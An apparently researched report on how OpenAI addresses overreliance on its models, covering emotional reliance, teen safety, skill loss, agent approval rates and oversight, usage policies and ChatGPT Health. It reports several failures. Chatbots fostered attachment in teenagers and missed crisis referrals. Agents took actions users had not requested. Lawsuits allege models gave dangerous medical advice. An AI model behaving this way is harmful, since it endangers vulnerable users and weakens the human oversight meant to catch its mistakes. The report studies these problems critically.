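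OpenAI's explanation is that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that real users keep pushing the model. Failures in these conversations may also be subtler and less severe. This explanation seems right for emotional reliance. A request for help with a crime is often recognisable from one message, but no single message turns a pleasant conversation into an unhealthy attachment. A model can learn to handle the cases its developer anticipated and still do no better with real users, so the results are also a reason to be careful with the 97.6% from October 2025, which came from a different set of conversations, in text.

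Before release, OpenAI's red teamers tested for emotional reliance, and their early findings made it one of the first areas to work on. OpenAI said later rounds confirmed that the fixes were robust, but the scores on real speech cast some doubt on that claim.

### MentalHealthBench

A fixed test cannot show how a conversation would have continued if the model had answered differently. By July 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI was also reporting mental health tests in which simulated users try to get the model to give bad replies. These tests are closer to how attachment develops, although a simulated user cannot become attached.

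On September 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* announced an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI justifies it by arguing that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies. People also ask ChatGPT about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone they care about. An answer to these questions can be poor without being dangerous, for example if it takes the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only their account.

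According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news item, MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria for judging the replies. If so, each conversation has about four criteria of its own, and a reply can earn partial credit, which is more informative than a single acceptable-or-unacceptable verdict. OpenAI had added the benchmark to its safety reporting by October 7, when it published a card for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

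Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can run it on any model and dispute its criteria, which they could not do with the October 2025 test. It still measures only the replies, so finding out whether better replies leave people less lonely or dependent would take another study like the one with MIT, preferably longer and with a comparison group that does not use a chatbot.

### ChatGPT for Teens

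On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence in these users, use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also published its first dedicated safety tests for users under 18 that month, in a card for an update to GPT-5.6.

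Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the product through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to pause marketing the product. The testers ran a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of account after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

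A child safety group found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person, despite OpenAI's new rules, and rated it high risk for its effect on human connection. Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. The rating of unacceptable was due more to other failures, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, groups into five areas. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Parents linked to more than a dozen new accounts received no alert when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

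Repeating the prompts makes this a better test than a single round, but OpenAI also updated the underlying model in August, so some of the changes the testers saw may be due to that update and not to the teen features. The Institute takes money from the AI industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control.

Their results also point to a weakness in how ChatGPT identifies teenagers, who get the extra protection only if it knows or guesses their age. The testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in conversation, but over many days it never switched those accounts to the teen version. Even if a model scored perfectly on OpenAI's tests for under-18s, many of them could still get the adult version.

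### How much of overreliance does it cover?

Emotional reliance comes from dependence, the third part of the 2023 definition of overreliance. Both overreliance and emotional reliance involve a user relying on a model more than is good for them, and OpenAI has worried about humanlike style in connection with both. In OpenAI's experiment with MIT, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it.

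The emotional reliance category leaves out most other kinds of overreliance. A lawyer who feels nothing for ChatGPT but files a brief full of cases it invented is badly overreliant on it, though not emotionally. A widower who talks to it every evening and no longer calls his children is emotionally reliant on it, even though he checks whatever it tells him. OpenAI's test would look for bad replies to the widower but would not cover the lawyer's case.

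Emotional reliance probably got its own test partly because it is easier to detect in a conversation than belief in a false answer. Someone who believes a false answer usually says thank you or nothing, while people who are attached to ChatGPT often tell it so, and a grader can see whether the reply encourages them. Those messages also let OpenAI estimate how many users are affected, which it has not done for people who believe false answers.

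The definition also excludes practical dependence. In the MIT experiment, heavy users who kept to non-personal topics tended to become more dependent, but their chats would contain few declarations of affection for a grader to find. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance would miss a person who can no longer write an email or plan a week without ChatGPT but who has plenty of friends and no special feelings about the model.

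## What became of the warnings about lost skills and weak oversight?

OpenAI responded to both warnings mainly with product features. It does not appear to have created a named evaluation for either one, even in its 2026 system cards. The closest tests in those cards measure whether a model makes factual errors, admits obstacles or encourages emotional reliance. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025 to support learning. It also trained its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, to ask for confirmation before important steps so that people stay in charge. OpenAI's rules on professional review of advice and the Model Spec's support for human agency also reflect parts of the warnings. Researchers have found that people often learn less when AI does the work, and often approve an agent's actions without checking them.

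### Skills that people did not gain

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned that dependence on the model might hinder people from developing new skills, or even make them lose skills they already had. The evidence for the first effect is much better, because researchers can teach something new to one group with AI and another without it in an afternoon, while an established skill may take months to fade.

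Bastani and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths problems. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some had no AI. According to the public broadcaster KQED, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test of the same topic. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and largely avoided the harm on the test. In both AI groups, practice scores were a poor guide to what students had learned. The students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less of the new topic, rather than losing maths they already knew.

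*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in working programmers. The study came from a research programme at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The 52 participants all used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half were allowed to consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

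The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

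Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
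| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in both the first and last rows let the assistant write their code, but those in the last row then made sure they understood it. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so people who ask for explanations may simply be better learners.

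Keeping participants from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

Grace Liu's *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people did mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension and other tasks. People did better while they had AI, then did worse without it and gave up more often. A review of such trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), puts the later deficit at about 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used AI would score at about the 34th percentile of the comparison group. The deficit was concentrated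 among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

AI does not always reduce learning. The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without an AI assistant. Those who had been free to use one beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned.

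Newer work has also looked at why people ask for help. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people without AI, let them request simulated AI help on further puzzles, then tested them again without it. People requested help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse on the final test. The second result is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people who ask for help may differ from others in motivation or other ways the first test didn't capture.

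Non-experimental evidence shows only correlations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had been on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Those competitors may have used AI differently, or the competitions may have selected people who had already learned the skill.

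### Skills that people may have lost

The main evidence that professionals lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at several centres measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI to 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

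At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The result surprised Romańczyk, who speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

However, the study was observational, a limitation that the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) also notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so something else that changed over the same period, such as patient characteristics other than age and sex, may have lowered the rate. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws a more reassuring conclusion from a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues. Lost skill is a plausible explanation for the fall, but nobody has shown that AI caused it.

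### Study mode

On July 29, 2025, OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT. It gives students guiding questions, hints and short quizzes adapted to their level instead of the answer. "Learning requires friction," OpenAI's head of education, Leah Belsky, said in *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature* (Langreo, 2025). Her view fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of why people who had to fix their own errors did better.

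Students can switch study mode off at any point in a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presents this as flexibility, and it probably makes sense for an adult who needs to learn one thing and look up another. But a student who wants to finish the homework can turn the mode off and get the solution, and people who ask for solutions tend to learn less. The Turkish students assigned the hint-giving chatbot had no such switch, so their good result doesn't show that an optional mode would work.

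OpenAI built study mode from written instructions rather than by training a new model. It drafted the instructions with teachers and other specialists and could revise them quickly. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. As evidence, its announcement quoted students who liked the feature, including one who said that a three-hour session had finally made a difficult topic clear. OpenAI promised longer-term studies of how students learn with AI. Those studies would need to test students without ChatGPT, because the Turkish experiment shows that performance with a chatbot can be a misleading measure of learning.

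### When the model acts

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by buying the wrong product or deleting a file. The user can stop the mistake by refusing to approve the step, or find it afterwards by checking the result. Approval is more important when a step is hard to undo.

Approving steps well is hard because most requests are harmless. After correctly approving forty requests, a user has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Reviewing the result can also be hard, particularly when it is code the reviewer did not write. This requires reading and debugging the code, and debugging was the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. Letting AI do the work may therefore make people worse at supervising it, which connects the two warnings.

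OpenAI's first widely available agent of this kind was Operator, which used its own web browser to do tasks for people. In an addendum about an improved version released in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases where it should have, up from 92% for the old one. It asked before every financial transaction in the test. It also refused some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions.

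Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a rate of 91% for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's abilities with research tools and a terminal for running code. OpenAI believed the true rate was higher because the test wrongly counted some successes as failures. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and for changing document access, and 99.9% for sending important messages. The card also reported slightly lower rates for the two Operator models than OpenAI had published in May, so small differences between these figures probably mean little.

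These rates measure how often the model asks for confirmation, but oversight also depends on the user reading and understanding the request. OpenAI's "watch mode" comes closer to checking that the user is paying attention. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This can establish that someone is present, but not that they are following what the agent does. An OpenAI help page from June 2026 still listed both confirmations and watch mode, and warned that they do not eliminate all risks.

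### How often people check

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people respond to an agent's permission requests. It did so to explain why it was replacing most of those requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

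The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. This fits OpenAI's 2023 prediction that users would come to pay less attention to a model's warnings, although the testers were responding to requests within one session, not to hedges over months. As in Skitka's flight simulation, the testers had nothing of their own at risk.

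A rough calculation shows why the user's attention matters more than how often the agent asks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions and asks the user about 91% of them, as ChatGPT agent did in OpenAI's test. If users catch 13.6% of those they see, they stop about 124. If the agent always asked, they would stop only 136. If it still asked about 91% but users caught half of those, they would stop 455. These totals are only an illustration, because the figures come from different products and different kinds of action.

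People without a technical background did better in a small experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport, and 12 let it read their recent bank transactions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because people can welcome a helpful step they didn't request.

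Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could always allow an action, never allow it, or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action individually. People felt similarly in control whichever system they used, so feeling in control is poor evidence that someone is exercising control. Yan assigned some of the rule-setting group later and not at random, which makes the comparison less certain.

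The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Yan described each action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient, whereas a coding agent typically shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had not told the user enough. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they do engage with requests they can understand. (They may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.)

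In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described considering each of an AI agent's approval requests before deciding, another said they clicked through repeated requests without looking closely, and a third said they sometimes turned the requests off. OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own users. It now lets a second AI agent handle many approvals in its coding tool, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

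Experienced users may be supervising differently rather than giving up oversight. The Decoder reports Anthropic data showing that new users let a coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Stepping in when something looks wrong can be a better use of attention than approving every action, but it works only for mistakes that people can see and still reverse.

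There is less evidence on how often people review the finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, the publisher is little known, and someone may have read a change without leaving a formal review.

### When is it reasonable to hand over a skill?

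People give up skills all the time, often for good reasons. Most drivers with satellite navigation no longer need to plan a route from a paper map, and they have better uses for the hours they would spend practising. A programmer who lets AI handle an unfamiliar library may be making the same choice. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so learning nothing about Trio was reasonable for anyone who would never use it again.

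This argument holds only if the tool is reliable on the tasks people actually give it, including unusual ones, and if people can notice its failures without the skill they have given up. Somebody who cannot read code may not notice a security flaw until an attacker uses it, whereas a driver soon notices directions that lead into a field.

The tool must also be available when it matters, or the person must be able to manage without it. Suppose that using AI really did lower endoscopists' adenoma detection rate in examinations without it from 28.4% to 22.4%. Suppose also that their rate with AI is 32%, a figure invented for this example. Patients as a group would then benefit only if doctors had AI in more than 62.5% of examinations. Even then, patients examined while the system was down would be less likely to have an adenoma found than if their doctors had never used AI.

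Finally, the person must not need the lost skill for anything else. The argument is weakest here for students, who practise algebra partly so that they can learn what comes next. It is also weak for anyone who supervises an agent in their own field. A company could reasonably let most of its programmers stop writing routine code if it kept enough people who could diagnose a failure. But beginners have traditionally learned to do that through the routine work that companies now give to agents.

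## What do OpenAI's usage policies ask of developers and users?

OpenAI's current usage policies require people who build or offer AI tools to involve a licensed professional when those tools give others tailored advice that needs a licence. The policies set no such condition for someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash or lease. For that person, OpenAI relies mainly on its terms of use, where it tells users to check the model's output themselves. Rules of this kind are older than the GPT-4 system card, and OpenAI does not link any of them to a red teamer's finding in either the card or the policies.

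### Four versions of the rule on advice

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, under policies it had updated a month earlier. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) allowed tailored legal or financial advice only if a qualified person reviewed the information. They also prohibited using the models to tell people whether they had a certain condition or how to treat one, with no exception for answers a doctor had checked.

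OpenAI has revised the policies four times since, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). A rewrite in January 2024 put legal, medical and financial advice under one rule for developers who use the API. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29 of that year, replaced the separate rules for each product with a single set. The newest version took effect on November 20, 2026.

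| In force from | What the advice needs | Disclaimer | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15, 2023 | Legal and financial: review by a qualified person. Health: no diagnosis or treatment instructions at all | Required in consumer products for medicine, finance and law | Everyone for the advice rule, developers for the disclaimer |
| January 10, 2024 | Legal, medical and financial: review by a qualified professional | Developers must disclose the use of AI | Developers who use the API |
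| October 29, 2025 | Any advice that requires a licence: "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | None | Everyone |
| November 20, 2026 | Same as in 2025 | None, but nobody may imply that the AI has professional credentials | People who build or offer AI tools for others |

OpenAI's 2023 policy did not allow, for example, an app that tells customers whether their rash is shingles. From January 2024, a developer could offer such an app if a qualified professional reviewed the advice and the app disclosed that it used AI. Since October 2025, OpenAI has required only the "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional and no longer requires the disclosure.

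A doctor can be involved in the app without reviewing every answer. If the app gives 1,000 answers a day and a doctor spends two minutes on each, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours of doctors' time a day. A doctor who helped design the app and reads a sample of answers each week is also involved, but most wrong answers would reach customers before anyone checked them. The policy does not specify which arrangement is appropriate. It also no longer names financial advice, so the rule covers such advice only where giving it requires a licence.

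The 2026 version narrowed the rule to tools that "provide others" with advice. OpenAI did not announce this change. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not mention the rule on advice, although it mentions clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses", which may be meant to include the change. Many people still count as builders, because any ChatGPT user can make and share a customised version of the chatbot, called a GPT. OpenAI holds the maker responsible for following the usage policies, so a nurse who shares a GPT that advises patients on their medicines would have to comply.

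The ban on implying that an AI has credentials was also new in 2026. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, had already pointed companies to AB 489, a California law against AI products that imply they hold a medical licence. OpenAI doesn't say whether the law prompted its rule.

The October 2025 policy also addressed weak oversight by prohibiting the automation of high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as medicine, employment and credit. In 2026, OpenAI extended this rule to actions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The new wording suits agents better, since an agent that files a visa application is clearly taking an action but may not be deciding anything.

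### Did ChatGPT stop giving medical and legal advice?

ChatGPT continued to give medical and legal advice after OpenAI's new usage policy took effect on October 29, 2025, although several news outlets reported that it had stopped. On November 1, the news channel NEXTA posted on X that ChatGPT would no longer give medical, legal or financial advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* repeated the claim and attributed the supposed change to fear of lawsuits. The Decoder found the same rumour on LinkedIn.

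Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied on X on November 3 that the claim was "not true" and that the model's behaviour had not changed. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reproduces his post. On November 5, CTV News still reported that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. A forum user's copy, usonian's *OpenAI ends legal and medical advice on ChatGPT* (2025), preserves the story's original opening. The revised story, CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*, begins with OpenAI's denial.

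The reporters had mistaken a rule about what people may do for an instruction to the model. OpenAI can change what its customers may do without retraining its models. ChatGPT was still drafting contracts on request in mid-November, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

The policy's wording made the mistake easier because it barred using OpenAI's services for the "provision of tailored advice" without specifying who was advising whom. Someone who asked ChatGPT about their own contract could reasonably have thought the rule applied to them. Tom's Guide read it as a warning not to apply ChatGPT's advice to other people without consulting a professional, which is close to what OpenAI wrote a year later.

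Singhal also denied that this was a new change to OpenAI's terms. He was right about the basic rule, because OpenAI had restricted tailored advice since at least February 2023. But OpenAI had removed the duty to disclose the use of AI, required a professional's involvement instead of a professional's review, and extended the rule from API developers to everyone.

Several lawyers thought the policy was meant to protect OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg that the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel agreed that the wording shifted liability but doubted it would be enough in court. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice, which is harder to show when the provider has told users to consult a professional. OpenAI did not respond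 to Bloomberg's question about its intent. Roberts expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

### What users agree to

The terms of use come closer to addressing overreliance than the usage policies do. On the day GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) warned that output might be incorrect and told users they "should" evaluate its accuracy as appropriate, including by human review. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individual users, says they "must" do so. The 2026 terms add that users should not rely on output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and repeat this in capital letters as something users agree to.

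In both versions, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A free user who follows a wrong answer could therefore recover at most $100, unless local law overrides the limit.

The 2026 terms also forbid using what ChatGPT writes about someone in ways that could affect them legally or materially, for example in medical decisions. OpenAI probably meant decisions about other people, such as a landlord's choice of tenants. But read literally, the clause would also stop patients from using ChatGPT's summary of their own test results to decide on a treatment.

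OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set more specific duties. A spokesperson referred the reporter who asked about the bromide poisoning to these terms. They say that OpenAI's services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for medical organisations, are told that they should always verify its information and not base decisions about a patient mainly or entirely on it. People who use OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, must set limits and review what the agents do, with as much oversight as the task and its possible consequences require.

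Developers have also had a guide called the safety best practices since at least October 2022, when OpenAI updated it. The guide recommends that a person review outputs before anyone uses them, and that developers understand and communicate the model's limitations. The reviewer needs enough information to find errors, such as the original notes when checking a model's summary of a meeting. The guide is advice, but OpenAI can suspend customers who break the usage policies, which are conditions of access.

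### Do warnings change what people do?

ChatGPT also displays a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice may not have much effect, since a reminder to verify made no difference to the students in Skitka's study. By contrast, first-person hedges did reduce reliance when Kim and colleagues tested them. Neither study tested ChatGPT's notice, so any conclusion about it is tentative.

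One likely reason for the difference is that a permanent notice doesn't show which answers are doubtful. If five of a model's next 100 answers are wrong, a user has to check all 100 to be sure of finding the five, which few people have time to do.

The tone of the answer can also make users less likely to heed the notice. CTV News describes a University of British Columbia study in which ChatGPT's language on medical matters seemed more convincing and agreeable than real people's. It also reports that doctors see patients arrive with their minds made up, often citing advice from AI tools.

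AI companies have dropped many of the medical warnings that their models used to include in answers, O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at MIT, told O'Donnell that dropping the warnings makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the tools more. He has found in his research that people generally overtrust AI on health questions. He objects that leaving the judgement to users lets a company free itself of "the obligation to provide the correct advice".

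Pataranutaporn's prediction depends on the old warnings having had some effect. That is plausible if they appeared only on health answers, because they would have stood out more than a notice on every screen. But if models attached the same sentence to every health answer, users could have learned to skip it.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI encourages people to use ChatGPT for health questions but tells them not to use it for diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a dedicated health feature and estimated that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT can then explain recent test results, help them prepare for an appointment, or suggest changes to their diet and exercise.

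OpenAI first gave a small group access to ChatGPT's health feature, then opened it to adults in the United States in July. According to *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considered its strongest model for health questions. People who could not afford a subscription, some of whom probably also had trouble paying for a doctor, therefore got the weaker model.

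OpenAI says the product supports medical care and does not replace it. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that newer models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, look up recent research and send users to a professional. More than 260 doctors helped OpenAI create HealthBench, a test of whether answers are safe and clear and encourage follow-up care when needed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also makes a case based on access. It examines how people use ChatGPT in "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital, and notes that about ten rural hospitals a year have closed or stopped taking inpatients since 2010.

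The argument about access is good, because refusing to answer someone with no doctor nearby also does harm. But it makes the terms of use less realistic, because the people OpenAI describes in the report would find it much harder to follow the advice to "ask a professional" than someone with a family doctor would.

It is also difficult to explain test results without approaching diagnosis. If a user's record lists kidney disease and the latest test shows high potassium, a useful explanation has to connect the two. A company that sold the same service as ChatGPT Health through OpenAI's API would have to consider whether this was advice that requires a licence and, if so, involve a licensed professional. The usage policies apply to OpenAI's customers, not to OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT Health gives information and not licensed advice, but its customers could say the same of their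 own products.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of medical problems. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports serious concerns about its safeguards for suicidal users. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reports that ChatGPT Health told 64% of the simulated patients who did not need immediate care to go to an emergency room. It was also almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms after a simulated friend or patient said that they weren't serious. Playing down symptoms is the more dangerous error, because frightened patients and their relatives often say that the symptoms aren't serious.

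OpenAI objected that the study misinterpreted how people use ChatGPT Health. Simulated cases can't show what real patients would have typed, or whether they would have followed the advice. Real results could therefore be better or worse than the study found, which supports the view of Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor who was not involved in the research, that independent evaluation should be routine. Other experts were more positive. Peter Chang of the University of California, Irvine, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data* that the product was a step in the right direction, but advised people to treat its answers as a starting point and not do exactly what it says.

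On July 22, 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health launched in the US, a former Florida pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI. According to CBINEWS, Winters alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and large swings in blood pressure, advised him to stay in his recliner, and told him the symptoms would have to return eight to ten times before they deserved attention. He says he put off treatment for about six weeks and nearly died in July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, among other things, and wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until an independent audit finds it safe.

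OpenAI denies the claims. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*. He argued that blaming chatbots alone for failures in a person's care is misguided and could keep people from useful tools. Winters used an older model before ChatGPT Health existed, so his case is weak evidence about the new product. If his account is accurate, however, the terms of use did not prevent a severe example of the harm they are supposed to prevent.

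Others have sued since. A lawsuit reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI broke California law. Dupré's *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026) reports that a family sued in October over the death of a woman who, they allege, stopped taking her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice. Overreliance can also impose legal costs on people who never used the model. In March the insurer Nippon Life had sued OpenAI in Illinois over AI-generated legal guidance. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* blames that guidance for extensive and costly litigation.

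### Did red teaming lead to these rules?

Red teamers could have influenced the 2023 rule on advice. OpenAI published it a month before the GPT-4 card but six months after it began recruiting them, so their early findings could have reached the people who wrote it. But the rule seems to have an older origin. In the changelog, OpenAI describes the February 2023 update as more specific guidance for industries it had already considered high risk. It had also set requirements for different categories of application by June 2022, two months before the recruiting began.

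OpenAI's reason for the rule on legal advice at the time, quoted by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, was that its models "are not fine-tuned to provide legal advice". OpenAI had trained the models itself, so it did not need a red team to find this out. This reason would be less convincing for health today, since hundreds of doctors have helped OpenAI develop and test its models' answers.

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI says that technical changes and "policy and enforcement levers" reduced risk in many of the areas the experts identified. Those levers may include the usage policies, but the card does not connect the experts with any rule on professional advice. The changelog gives no reason for the October 2022 update to the safety best practices. The main recommendation in those practices was human review, and Chen and colleagues had already called for human oversight of Codex in 2021.

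OpenAI's service terms tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to analyse medical images with it. This is the rule that most resembles a red-team finding, because outside experts found in 2023 that GPT-4V was inconsistent at reading scans. But the clause also excludes heart-monitor signals and genetic sequences, and its wording closely follows the part of US law that exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, so OpenAI probably wrote it more for legal reasons than in response to testing.

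## What does the Model Spec say about how far to trust the model?

The Model Spec sets rules for what OpenAI's models should tell users when the models are unsure, but not for how much users should believe them. The models should admit doubt, avoid errors, refuse to flatter users, and support users' ties to other people. A model that did all this would give users better reasons to trust some answers more than others, but users could still ignore the doubts it expressed.

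### Eight versions

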